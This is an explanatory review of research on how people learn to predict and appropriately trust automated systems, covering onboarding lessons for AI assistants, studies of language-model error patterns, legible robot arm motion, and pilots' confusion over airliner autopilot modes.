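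The learners were online workers who answered questions about text passages with an AI system's help. For each example, they gave an answer and found out whether they and the system had been right. They then saw what similar questions had in common and wrote down a rule about when to trust the system. Only about half of them identified where the system failed. These people performed better afterwards, but the lesson may not be the only reason, since people who are good at spotting patterns may also be good at answering questions.

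### Lessons that state the rule

Two years later, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, put the rules into words for learners instead of relying on them to work the rules out. They first recorded how well people did a task alone, and in which cases they chose to use the AI system's answer. Software then placed similar cases close together and searched for regions where people would do better by relying on the system more, or less. A language model described each region in words. The software looked for cases that fitted the description but lay outside the region, or lay inside it but didn't fit the description, and the model revised the description to account for them.

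Each region became a lesson. The learner tried an example and got feedback, then read the rule, saw how accurate people and the AI system were in that region, and could browse more examples. At the end, learners repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The team tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people decided whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from the OpenAI language model GPT-3.5. Some people received live recommendations on whether to use the AI system's answer, either instead of the lessons or in addition to them. Each recommendation appeared next to the answer, with a description of the region. Everyone who worked with the AI system saw basic facts about it beforehand, including its average accuracy.

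| | Traffic lights: correct | Seconds per image | Exam questions: correct | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 | 52.8% | 30.6 |
| Person with AI system | 77.2% | 7.8 | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| The same, after lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 | 74.4% | 21.0 |
| The same, with live recommendations | 81.4% | 8.7 | 69.8% | 29.5 |
| The same, with both | 79.9% | 7.6 | 73.7% | 22.9 |

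In the traffic light task, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI system without them (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). They also cut almost two seconds from each decision. Live recommendations led to about the same accuracy as lessons, but people who had to read them took 8.7 seconds per image instead of 5.9.

The experiment compared giving people the same kind of information before a task and during it, and people were faster when they got it beforehand. This is not quite a test of displaced transparency in Miller's sense, because the lessons covered where the system fails and not its intentions or reasoning.

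It is unclear how much stating the rules contributed. Another group took a simpler course that gave feedback on examples from regions found by a different algorithm but stated no rules. They scored 80.4 per cent, too close to 82.6 to rule out chance. Some of the gain may have come from practice with feedback.

On the exam questions, lessons did not improve accuracy. Live recommendations on their own seemed to reduce it, though chance could explain the drop (p = 0.10 after correction), and people took six seconds longer per question.

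### Clips shown before a takeover

Robots and self-driving cars act continuously, so their operators have to learn when to step in. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) taught this with a policy summary instead of real-time explanations. The summary is a set of recordings that the operator watches beforehand to learn the machine's policy, which is how it chooses an action in each situation.

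To choose the recordings, the researchers used a computer program in place of the viewer. The program learned from a candidate set of recordings and then predicted what the machine would do in recordings it had not seen. A set scored higher when the program gave more probability to the actions the machine actually took. A search procedure then mixed recordings from high-scoring sets to find better sets.

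A simulated car on a four-lane highway drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it used a crude policy built around a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. The researchers showed each of 160 people five recordings from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. Participants then watched pairs of scenes that stopped partway and chose the one in which they would take over. Half the pairs had a correct answer, because the car in one scene was about to drive badly. People who had seen the high-scoring set chose correctly more often (p = 0.02).

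Every participant saw a summary, so the result shows that a good summary works better than a poor one, but not that it works better than no summary. Participants also viewed a stopped scene, while a driver has to decide in a moving car.

In an earlier pilot study, people who had seen a crash in the summary tended to identify the machine by its crashes, regardless of its speed or lane changes. Viewers may remember little besides the crash, although the program gives crashes no special weight.

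With several machines, the summary also has to show how they work together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about coordination better with a summary designed for teams than with separate flowcharts of each machine's most likely sequence of tasks. Separate flowcharts can mislead because two robots may each choose the north door more often than any other and still never go there together. Participants' ratings showed only a limited preference for the team summary.

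### Predicting where language models fail

All these courses assume that the conditions under which the system fails are simple enough to teach. This is reasonable for a car that fails in only one lane, a flaw the researchers built in themselves. It is less reasonable for a large language model, which answers questions on almost anything and has failures that nobody designed.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing a model get one question right or wrong and then judging how likely it was to get another right. People generalised so consistently that software could predict their judgements, but the models' successes and failures did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on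 the questions people chose to give them. A plausible reason is that people trust a capable model in many areas, including some where it fails.

Lessons could correct these expectations if the failures form patterns worth teaching. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) argued that descriptions of an AI system should give people something to act on, be short enough to remember, and focus on behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, turned this kind of advice into two measures. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. If a model makes 100 errors, 30 of them on fraction problems,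 and gets 40 fraction problems right, then "fractions" has a coverage of 30 per cent and an error ratio of 0.75.

Stringham and colleagues considered a topic worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one question in three wrong. They tested this on school mathematics problems sorted into 49 skills. GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors, and the newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent. The count leaves out a skill on which accuracy was zero, which would have been the easiest to teach people about, because including it would have skewed the comparison.

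The better model's errors followed fewer patterns, and most of them fell outside the one pattern that remained. The researchers point out that the failures may still follow patterns other than school topics. Even then, people would learn these patterns slowly from experience. If a system fails in a particular way once in a hundred uses, someone who needs to see that failure nine times to recognise it would need about 900 uses.

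### Why the exam lessons seemed to fail

Stringham and colleagues used these measures to find out why the lessons on exam questions had not worked in 2023. GPT-3.5's mistakes on those questions also had teachable patterns, so the more likely cause was the software that searched for them. They tested the software on patterns they already knew about and rated its descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its average rating never exceeded 3.25, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. A simpler method, giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, averaged close to 4 in several of the tests.

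The other possible problem was the measure of success. Scoring the final answers tests both whether people recognise that the model will probably be wrong and whether they can do better. People working alone got only 52.8 per cent of the exam questions right, so many who correctly distrusted the model had no better answer to give.

Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people only whether they would use the model for each question. Participants answered 20 questions, studied the 2023 study's descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, and answered the same questions again. Eighteen participants got better at anticipating failures (p = 0.0009, d = 0.88).

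The effect is large, but no comparison group went through both rounds without the lesson, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had piloted the task with six online workers, but only two gave answers that suggested they had understood it.

The lesson also made some predictions worse. Accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 13 to 87 per cent for questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent for moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent for machine learning. Each figure is based on few answers. The researchers found that people seemed to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't really fit them. Someone who learns a rule also has to recognise when it applies, because applying it to the wrong question leaves them more misled than before they learned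 it.

The value of predicting a system's failure without knowing the right answer depends on the job. A student who distrusts a model's answer can look up the correct one, but an operator with seconds to act benefits from the prediction only if a fallback is ready.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are both obsolete, so a list of their weak subjects would mislead people who use a current model. The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o suggests that people will have less to learn from lessons on school topics as models improve, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

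### Feeling able to predict

The easiest way for a trainer to find out whether a course has worked is to ask the learners. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire that measures how well people feel they can predict a system. People rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

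Two statements cover each of three aspects of the feeling: whether the person has seen enough of the system's behaviour, whether the behaviour follows consistent reasons and patterns, and whether the person can predict it overall. The distinction matters because more experience helps only when the behaviour has a pattern, and even someone who knows exactly how a die works can't predict the next throw.

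To check the questionnaire, Schuff and colleagues showed 200 people examples of a made-up system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Scores differed clearly with the number of examples and the amount of randomness, as they should if the questionnaire works.

They then compared the feeling with the ability, using another 200 people and a simple program that rated restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program added up scores for individual words, and it produced some odd ratings, such as positive for "Wasn't good...". Participants studied 20 of its ratings, predicted its ratings of new sentences, and filled in the questionnaire.

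The correlation between feeling able to predict and predicting correctly was 0.05. With 200 people, the true value probably lies between about −0.1 and 0.2, so the link is weak at best. In a statistical model that also included trust, response time and other factors, people who felt more able to predict did make somewhat better predictions (p = 0.01), while people who trusted the program more made worse ones.

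The two measures also responded to different changes. When the researchers added random noise to the program's word scores, people's predictions became much less accurate, but they felt just as able to make them. People who saw the important words highlighted felt more able to predict than those who saw the same information in a bar chart, but their predictions were no better. The groups with noise had only 25 people each, so the study could have missed a small drop in how able people felt.

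Schuff and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains why people noticed randomness in the shape sorter and missed it in the review program. People have their own opinions about whether a review is positive, and they may have mistaken these for knowledge of the program. With abstract shapes, they had only the examples to learn from. If that is right, experienced operators are especially likely to make the same mistake, because they have strong opinions about what the machine ought to do. A trainer can check for this by asking them to predict what the machine will do in specific situations, including some near the edge of its behaviour envelope, and comparing their predictions with what it does.

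## Robot arm motion that reveals its goal

A person can know a machine's habits well and still not know what it is about to do. Someone who has packed boxes next to a robot arm for a month may be able to predict the path its hand will take to any item on the table, but not which item it will pick up next. Unless a screen or a colleague supplies that information, the person has to infer it from the arm's movement, which may last only a second or two.

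### Expected motion and revealing motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, based their work on two inferences people make when watching a partner move. If people know the goal, they infer the movement, and predictable motion matches what they expect. Otherwise, they infer the goal from the movement, and legible motion lets them do this quickly and confidently. Predictability has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere because it covers only the path to a known goal.

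A robot that moves in the expected way doesn't always make its intentions clear, though roboticists had often assumed it would. Suppose a red cup and a green cup stand side by side on a table, and the robot is going to pick up the green one, on the right. Someone who knows this expects the hand to go straight there, but the first half of a straight reach looks much like a reach for the red cup to anyone who doesn't know the target. If the hand swings out to the right first, an onlooker can rule out the red cup almost at once, but someone who already knew the target would find the swing odd. When the cups are at opposite ends of the table, a straight reach is both expected and clear from the start.

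In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare this to handwriting. People write in their usual scrawl in a diary, but more carefully in a note that somebody else has to read.

### Inferring the goal from part of a path

Psychologists have found that people, even infants, expect others to pursue their goals efficiently, and that they expect the same of robots. Dragan and Srinivasa turned this into a model of the observer. Every path has a cost C, which represents whatever the observer thinks the robot should economise on, such as distance. The cheapest path to a goal is the most predictable. Other paths remain possible, but their probability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

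P(path) ∝ exp(−C)

Now suppose that the observer has seen only the first part of a path. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal G is proportional to how likely G was beforehand, multiplied by how likely a robot heading for G would be to start this way. The second factor is the share of all paths to G that begin with the part already seen. Dragan and Srinivasa approximated each set of paths by its cheapest member, which gives

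P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−extra cost)

extra cost = cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to G − cheapest cost from the start to G

The extra cost is the size of the detour the robot would have made if G were its goal. The smaller the detour, the more probable it is that G is the goal.

The legibility score is the average probability that this observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with more weight on the early moments:

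legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can simply be the time remaining, T − t.

In a worked example, the cups are 10 centimetres apart and the hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them. Each path's score is its length in centimetres, and lower is better. (Dragan and Srinivasa's examples add up squared speed instead, which also gives a straight path the best score.) A straight reach to the green cup is 40.31 centimetres long. The exaggerated reach bows out to the right, putting the hand 6, 9 and 8 centimetres right of the centre line when it has moved 10, 20 and 30 centimetres forward.

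A quarter of the way through the exaggerated reach, the hand has travelled 11.66 centimetres. It is 30.02 centimetres from the green cup and 31.95 from the red one.

- Extra cost if the goal is green: 11.66 + 30.02 − 40.31 = 1.37
- Extra cost if the goal is red: 11.66 + 31.95 − 40.31 = 3.30

If both cups were equally likely beforehand, the odds on green are now e^(3.30 − 1.37), or about 6.9 to 1, a probability of 87 per cent. At the same stage of the straight reach, the extra costs are 0 and 0.41, so the odds are only 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent.

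| Share of the reach completed | None | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (quarters remaining) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of green, straight reach | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Probability of green, exaggerated reach | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weighted averages are 0.63 for the straight reach and 0.76 for the exaggerated one. An observer of the straight reach is not 87 per cent sure of the goal until the hand is five-eighths of the way there. If both reaches take two seconds, an observer of the exaggerated one is that sure three quarters of a second sooner.

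The exaggerated path is 2.3 centimetres longer than the straight one. To an observer who already knew the goal, it would seem only about a tenth as likely, since e^−2.3 is 0.1. All these figures assume an observer who considers a path 2.7 times less likely for each extra centimetre. An observer more tolerant of extra length would learn less from the same swing.

To produce legible motion, Dragan and Srinivasa's software starts with the predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction raises the score. This optimisation produced exaggerated movements like those animators use, although Dragan and Srinivasa had not programmed the software to exaggerate.

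### Tests with slowed-down videos

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a reach for one of two nearby objects. The mover was a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person whose head was cropped out so that gaze would not reveal the target. They slowed the videos down to reduce the effect of differences in reaction time.

Some participants drew the path they expected, watched both reaches, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched. The predictable reach scored 0.8 points higher on average, but this did not hold for HERB. The researchers then asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers, so no single cost formula would match all of them. One person thought its large hand would knock over the other object if it went straight, another thought it would move one joint at a time, and a third thought it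 would grasp the bottle from above.

The other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored nothing for a wrong answer and more points the earlier they gave a right one. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible reaches and 5.73 for predictable ones (p = 0.019), compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The type of motion accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores (η² = 0.02). The model's legibility scores for HERB's two reaches were also close, at 0.67 and 0.63, so a more exaggerated motion might have had a larger effect.

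The arm can swing too wide, but the formula doesn't account for this. The cost so far counts equally against every goal, so it cancels out when the modelled observer compares them. However far the hand wanders, this observer still assumes it is heading for one of the two cups. In Dragan and Srinivasa's two-goal example, the software can therefore keep raising the score by swinging the arm wider. A real observer would start to wonder whether the robot was broken, so Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) caps the cost of the path, a limit it calls a trust region.

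They tested seven ceilings on 297 people, using the dot and 28-second videos. This time the amount of exaggeration accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in scores. Scores rose up to a ceiling of 40 and then levelled off, without the drop the researchers had expected at 320, the highest ceiling. People who saw the widest swing, however, tended to answer either immediately or at the very end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half. Those who saw the moderate swing were more confident and more often right than those who saw either the straight path or the widest swing. People who saw the widest swing were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

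### Working beside a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a real robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so the person had to work out which cup the arm was reaching for. Each person worked with three kinds of motion: predictable, legible and "functional". Functional motion follows whatever collision-free route to the cup a standard planner finds. Every reach took the same time.

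In the main test, the robot made one reach with each kind of motion, with the possible cups close together. The researchers timed how long people took to name the colour or start reaching for the ingredients. People took 33 per cent less time with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were faster with legible motion. When the cups stood far apart, there was no difference, as the theory predicts. People responded much more slowly to functional motion than to either of the others. But the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths, so people might have responded faster to an average one.

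Much of the gain had disappeared by the time people finished their part of the job. Some who had identified the cup early lost time looking back at the robot to make sure. Fifteen of the 18 still finished sooner, but the average difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The robot generally took longer than its partner, so collecting the tea sooner would not have completed the order earlier.

Twelve people preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the straight reach, which was meant to be the predictable motion, and some called the straight reach "inefficient". In an online follow-up, 16 people compared the two motions without having to guess a goal, and they picked the straight reach as the one they had expected about 70 per cent of the time. Dragan and colleagues concluded that people who find a motion helpful persuade themselves that they expected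 it. As in Schuff and colleagues' questionnaire study, people's sense that they could predict a system was a poor guide to whether they actually could.

### Learning a robot's movements by watching

If people expect different things from the same robot, one remedy is to show them how it moves. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this in *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014). In an online study, they asked 25 people to learn how HERB moved by watching 13 videos of it reaching for a bottle in different places on a table. Before and after watching, the participants imagined how HERB would reach in six situations. For each situation, they then picked the movement they expected from three videos of clearly different movements.

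Correct choices rose from 62 to 77 per cent after training, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three options. The motion was fairly natural, and people could often predict it before any training. The researchers then changed the planner so that HERB moved its wrist less and its shoulder more, the opposite of what people do when they reach. With 24 new participants, accuracy rose only from 34 to 48 per cent. When the natural reach was among the options, 48 per cent still picked it after training, while 43 per cent picked the kind of motion they had just been watching.

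The unnatural arm followed its rule as consistently as the natural one, but consistency was not enough to make it predictable. This is probably because the rule concerned how seven joints share the work, which is hard to see in a video. By contrast, players in Bansal and colleagues' production line game learned the rule "fails on small circles", which describes something visible.

Training also did not help with bottle positions at the edge of the table, which the videos had left out. People who saw 21 or 29 videos of the unnatural motion did no better than those who saw 13, and those who saw 29 did slightly worse, possibly by chance. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) offers a possible reason. It treats the videos as partly repetition, the first step in a theory of classroom learning, and argues that people also need contrasting examples that show where a concept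 stops applying.

Another 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they could while feeling sure that the arm would not hit them. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimetres closer, and half of them were then too close to be safe. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer because it keeps people at a distance.

### Stepping in when a robot errs

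A robot's supervisor needs to recognise its goal early enough to prevent a mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people watch an arm put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times, and push it towards the right hole whenever they thought it necessary. Without help, the arm would have failed in a quarter or three quarters of the trials, depending on the group. Its motion was predictable, legible, or deliberately misleading. When it was misleading, the arm started towards holes it was not going to use.

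The researchers expected legible motion to bring earlier corrections and more accurate judgements about when to step in, but they found no evidence of either. Although people could have recognised the goal early from legible motion, their first correction came about 14 seconds into the movement. By then the more reliable robot had on average 16 per cent of its path left, and the less reliable one 4 per cent.

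The task may explain part of this. In half of the planned failures, the arm would have missed the holes and put the shape down near the right one, an error that a swing towards the correct side can't reveal. Each combination of reliability and motion also had only ten people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

The robot's record had a larger effect. People failed to correct 11 per cent of the unreliable robot's failures, compared with 3 per cent of the reliable robot's. They needlessly corrected 10 per cent of the reliable robot's successes, compared with 2 per cent of the unreliable robot's. Wang and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because they expected people to trust the reliable robot to finish. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with an incompetent one.

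Of the roughly one thousand people in these experiments, only 94 stood beside a real robot. The others watched videos or answered questions online, and the researchers describe no deadline of a few seconds in any of the tasks. Slow videos also make a small advantage look more useful than it would be in a fast motion. Recognising the goal a tenth of the motion earlier saves 2.8 seconds in a 28-second video, but only 0.2 seconds, about a person's reaction time, in a two-second reach.

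### Crowded tables and bad viewpoints

When three objects are in a row, the robot cannot indicate the middle one more clearly by exaggerating its motion, because a swing to either side would suggest the object on that side. The straight path is therefore the most legible. When there is an obstacle, the software may send the arm closer to it than people expect to show which of two goals the arm is reaching for, and a bystander could reasonably take that for a mistake.

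The model also uses positions in space and doesn't account for the observer's viewpoint. Someone at the right-hand end of the table would hardly notice the arm swinging to the right, because they would be looking along the line of the swing, but it would be obvious to someone facing the robot. A robot with partners on two sides of the table may have no single path that is clear to both.

### Motion with adjustable expressiveness

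Dragan and Srinivasa's method needs a formula that scores possible movements, and it runs quickly only if the formula is simple. Newer systems learn from examples instead. Many use a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a movement remains.

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, built a system with a setting that runs from −1 for ambiguous motion to 1 for legible motion. One model draws a path to suit the setting, and a second turns the path into commands for the arm. They suggest that maximum clarity might be useful when a robot is cooperating, efficiency when time is short, and ambiguity when it faces an adversary. They set the scale by ranking the training paths with a formula, so a setting of 1 means the top of that ranking. All the tests were in simulation, without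 human observers.

The team also had to choose between two ways to score the results. The first adds up the hand's distance from the wrong object, giving more weight to early moments. Its weakness is that a robot can raise the score by moving away from the wrong object in any direction. The second estimates how probable the true goal would seem from the hand's position alone.

In one simulated arm task, the same motions ranked differently on the two measures. On distance, an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, scored 3.95 and beat the most legible training examples, which scored 3.74. On probability, where lower is better, the examples were slightly ahead, with 0.0031 against 0.0033. Shi and colleagues' system tied with Legibility Diffuser on distance but did better on probability, at 0.0015. Some of these gaps are small, but an engineer could change which motions look better by choosing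 the measure, and only tests with people can show which measure deserves more weight.

In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) had the robot exaggerate its motion only when its target could be ambiguous. Their software draws an ellipse around the route from the hand to the target. If another possible target lies inside the ellipse, the software chooses a legible path, and otherwise it chooses an efficient one. To teach the system both styles, the researchers added two small modules to an already trained diffusion model. They trained one on the most legible fifth of their examples and the other on the most efficient fifth.

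The table gives average results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. Separation is the distance measure, and higher efficiency means a shorter path. Both are scaled so that 0 is the lowest value among the training examples and 1 is the highest.

| | Ambiguous scene: separation | Ambiguous scene: efficiency | Clear scene: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
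| Legibility Diffuser (always exaggerates) | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Exaggerates only when needed | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The adaptive system's motion was somewhat less clear in ambiguous scenes than that of a system that always exaggerates, but its paths were much shorter. It also worked on a real arm, though the team has not yet tested whether people read its motion more quickly. Generating a movement took about five seconds, roughly the same as with the ordinary diffusion model. Unless the robot's next target is known well in advance, that delay adds far more time than a clearer reach could save.

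### When the robot itself is unsure

Legible motion requires a settled goal. A robot may not have one if its camera is half blocked or its human partner has just done something unexpected. If it made an exaggerated swing towards a target and then abandoned it, it would mislead the people watching. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) propose that a robot's motion and fallback behaviour should become more predictable as its uncertainty grows. In conditions where developers have not validated it, the robot should fall back on simple behaviour that people recognise. If its motion cannot make its intention clear, it should give way or ask.

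They want motion to convey most of the information, with intent cues as a supplement. Some machines have to rely more on cues, such as symbols that show a fighter aircraft's next manoeuvre or screens that display a ground robot's plans.

The proposal concerns the edge of the behaviour envelope, where people nearby have the least experience. Pagliarani and colleagues have not tested it, and it depends on the robot detecting its own uncertainty. A robot that was wrong but detected no uncertainty would carry on as usual, which is the kind of undetected limit that worried the National Academies committee.

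They also address the problem that HERB's observers exposed, that nobody knows what cost formula people have in mind. Their solution is to collect people's demonstrations of a given task and estimate from them which motions people expect. Developers could then refine the estimate by recording when people intervene and treating the motions they leave alone as closer to what they expect. But Wang and colleagues' participants let one in nine of the unreliable robot's failures pass, so a robot that took every uncorrected movement as approved would probably learn some of its mistakes as normal.

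## Autopilot surprises in airliners and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner may fly straight and level for several minutes before doing something unexpected. Its crew therefore have to work out its next move from the autopilot's settings and what they know about those settings, whereas someone at a table with a robot arm can infer the arm's next move from its motion.

An autopilot mode is a rule for controlling the aircraft. In altitude hold, the autopilot keeps a set height, and in vertical speed mode it climbs or descends at a set rate. A flight management system adds modes that follow a programmed route, including its planned heights and speeds. Pilots type the route on a keyboard and choose modes with buttons on a separate panel. A row of abbreviations on the main flight display shows which modes are active.

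The system also changes modes without a command from the pilot. It may do this when the aircraft reaches a target, such as a selected altitude, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. For example, if a Boeing 737-300 pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system switches to another climb mode to keep the airspeed safe.

Pilots can change a mode by accident too. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) published a report from the captain of a DC-9 that had levelled off at about 34,000 feet. While cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe, the first officer knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into climb mode. Light turbulence hid the slow climb, and the crew noticed it only when an alert went off at 34,250 feet.

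### A descent that never began

A mode can mislead a crew even when nobody has pressed the wrong button. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens showed this with airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, using real airline checklists, while a camera system tracked their eyes. The researchers staged events such as a late change of runway and new altitude restrictions.

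One event concerned vertical navigation, or VNAV, which follows the programmed climb, cruise and descent. VNAV has several submodes. In VNAV PTH ("path"), the aircraft starts down at the top of descent, a point that the system has calculated. In VNAV ALT ("altitude"), it stays at its present height. The confusion developed in four steps:

1. The pilot was cruising in VNAV and received a change of cruising altitude.
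2. The aircraft ended up in VNAV ALT, and the pilot needed to restore VNAV PTH.
3. The display correctly showed "VNAV ALT". The aircraft flew level, as it would have in either submode.
4. At the top of descent, the aircraft carried on at the same height.

*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, presents its results as a warning to airlines that want to use eye trackers in training. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had VNAV PTH before the top of descent. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the words "VNAV ALT" and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

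The display showed these pilots what the system was doing, the first level of transparency, but not what to expect, the third. To work that out, they had to know how each submode behaves. The words "will not descend" would have stated the consequence directly, although nobody in this experiment tried such a display.

The eye tracker cannot show why the nine did nothing. They may have read "VNAV" and overlooked the last three letters, or read the whole label without knowing what it meant. Throughout the flight, pilots watched basic values such as speed and height far more than the mode display, and they often failed to check modes they had just selected. The researchers also inserted false mode labels, and very few of the pilots who looked at them acted. Their inaction is easier to excuse, because a pilot who sees the aircraft flying normally has some reason to disregard an odd label.

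Mumaw and Billman list the fatal crash of Asiana flight 214, which struck a sea wall at San Francisco in 2013, among the accidents in which crews lost track of a falling airspeed. The plane's autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep the speed steady, was in a mode labelled HOLD. It does not control airspeed in that mode, although the label suggests that it does.

### What pilots could say in advance

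The problem was already familiar in the early 1990s. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on several years of the researchers' own simulator studies. In one, 20 airline pilots flew a 737-300 training simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their conversion course. During the flight, an instructor gave them tasks and asked what the automation would do next.

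Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. They did much worse when they had to predict the system's behaviour or deal with something unusual.

| Task or question | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 |
| Predict the two main autothrottle labels during take-off | 5 |
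| Give the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave approach mode once it has locked on to the runway signals | 3 |

The first task shows how a gap in a mental model could cause an accident. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle keeps pushing the engines towards take-off power, so a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step when they described the procedure, and three of them realised what they had missed when the instructor prompted them. Of the four who disconnected it at once, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know why it mattered, but would still have stopped the aircraft safely.

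Flying experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the groups differed clearly on only three of the scenario's tasks. Pilots rarely abandon a take-off at 40 knots, so ordinary flights give them few chances to discover that they misunderstand the autothrottle.

Sarter and Woods also found that some pilots could recite a fact about the system but not use it in flight, which psychologists call inert knowledge. The simulator study was easier than a real emergency because the instructor told pilots not to hurry, but packing several rare events into an hour also made it harder. Its percentages therefore describe what pilots knew about unusual situations, not how often they get into trouble.

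The problem persisted with other aircraft and displays. In Johnson and Pritchett's *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995), 12 active airline pilots flew landing approaches in a mode that descends at a set angle. On one approach, the experimenter secretly engaged vertical speed mode instead, which made the aircraft descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the fast descent until the aircraft was well off its proper path, even though they had both a head-up display and the normal instruments.

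Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, tested the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time, in a simulation of complete flights. Pilots still made mode errors, and the automation still surprised them. They also seemed to have more opportunities to step in late, or not at all, when it did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that the system's greater independence and the closer links between its parts might be the cause.

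### Why the mode display was not enough

Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without having just received a command, the pilot's mental model of it has gaps, and feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. Crews usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than from a display. By then the aircraft had flown past the point where it should have descended, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and there might be little time left to recover.

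They wanted displays that highlight changes, show what should happen next and when, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance. Their model was the moving map, which shows where the aircraft is going as well as where it is. They thought a display of the vertical path would need the same qualities, though it would be harder to design. They also thought that telling pilots to watch the abbreviations more closely would achieve little. Adding an alarm for each problem as it came up would not help much either, because the crew would then have to sort through the alarms.

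In his 2000 presentation, Mumaw, who then worked in Boeing's safety department, also said that courses for computerised cockpits taught pilots how to operate the automation but not enough about why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode. He said pilots needed a "simple but complete" mental model that would let them reason about the system, and that better training would arrive sooner than new cockpit designs. Teaching pilots such a model during training is close to Miller's displaced transparency.

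### How often line pilots are surprised

Simulator scenarios are built to provoke surprises, so they cannot show how common surprises are. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts asked a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots how often they experienced them. Pilots reported about three surprises a year on average. The consequences were rarely serious, and fewer than 10 per cent of the cases the researchers reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state.

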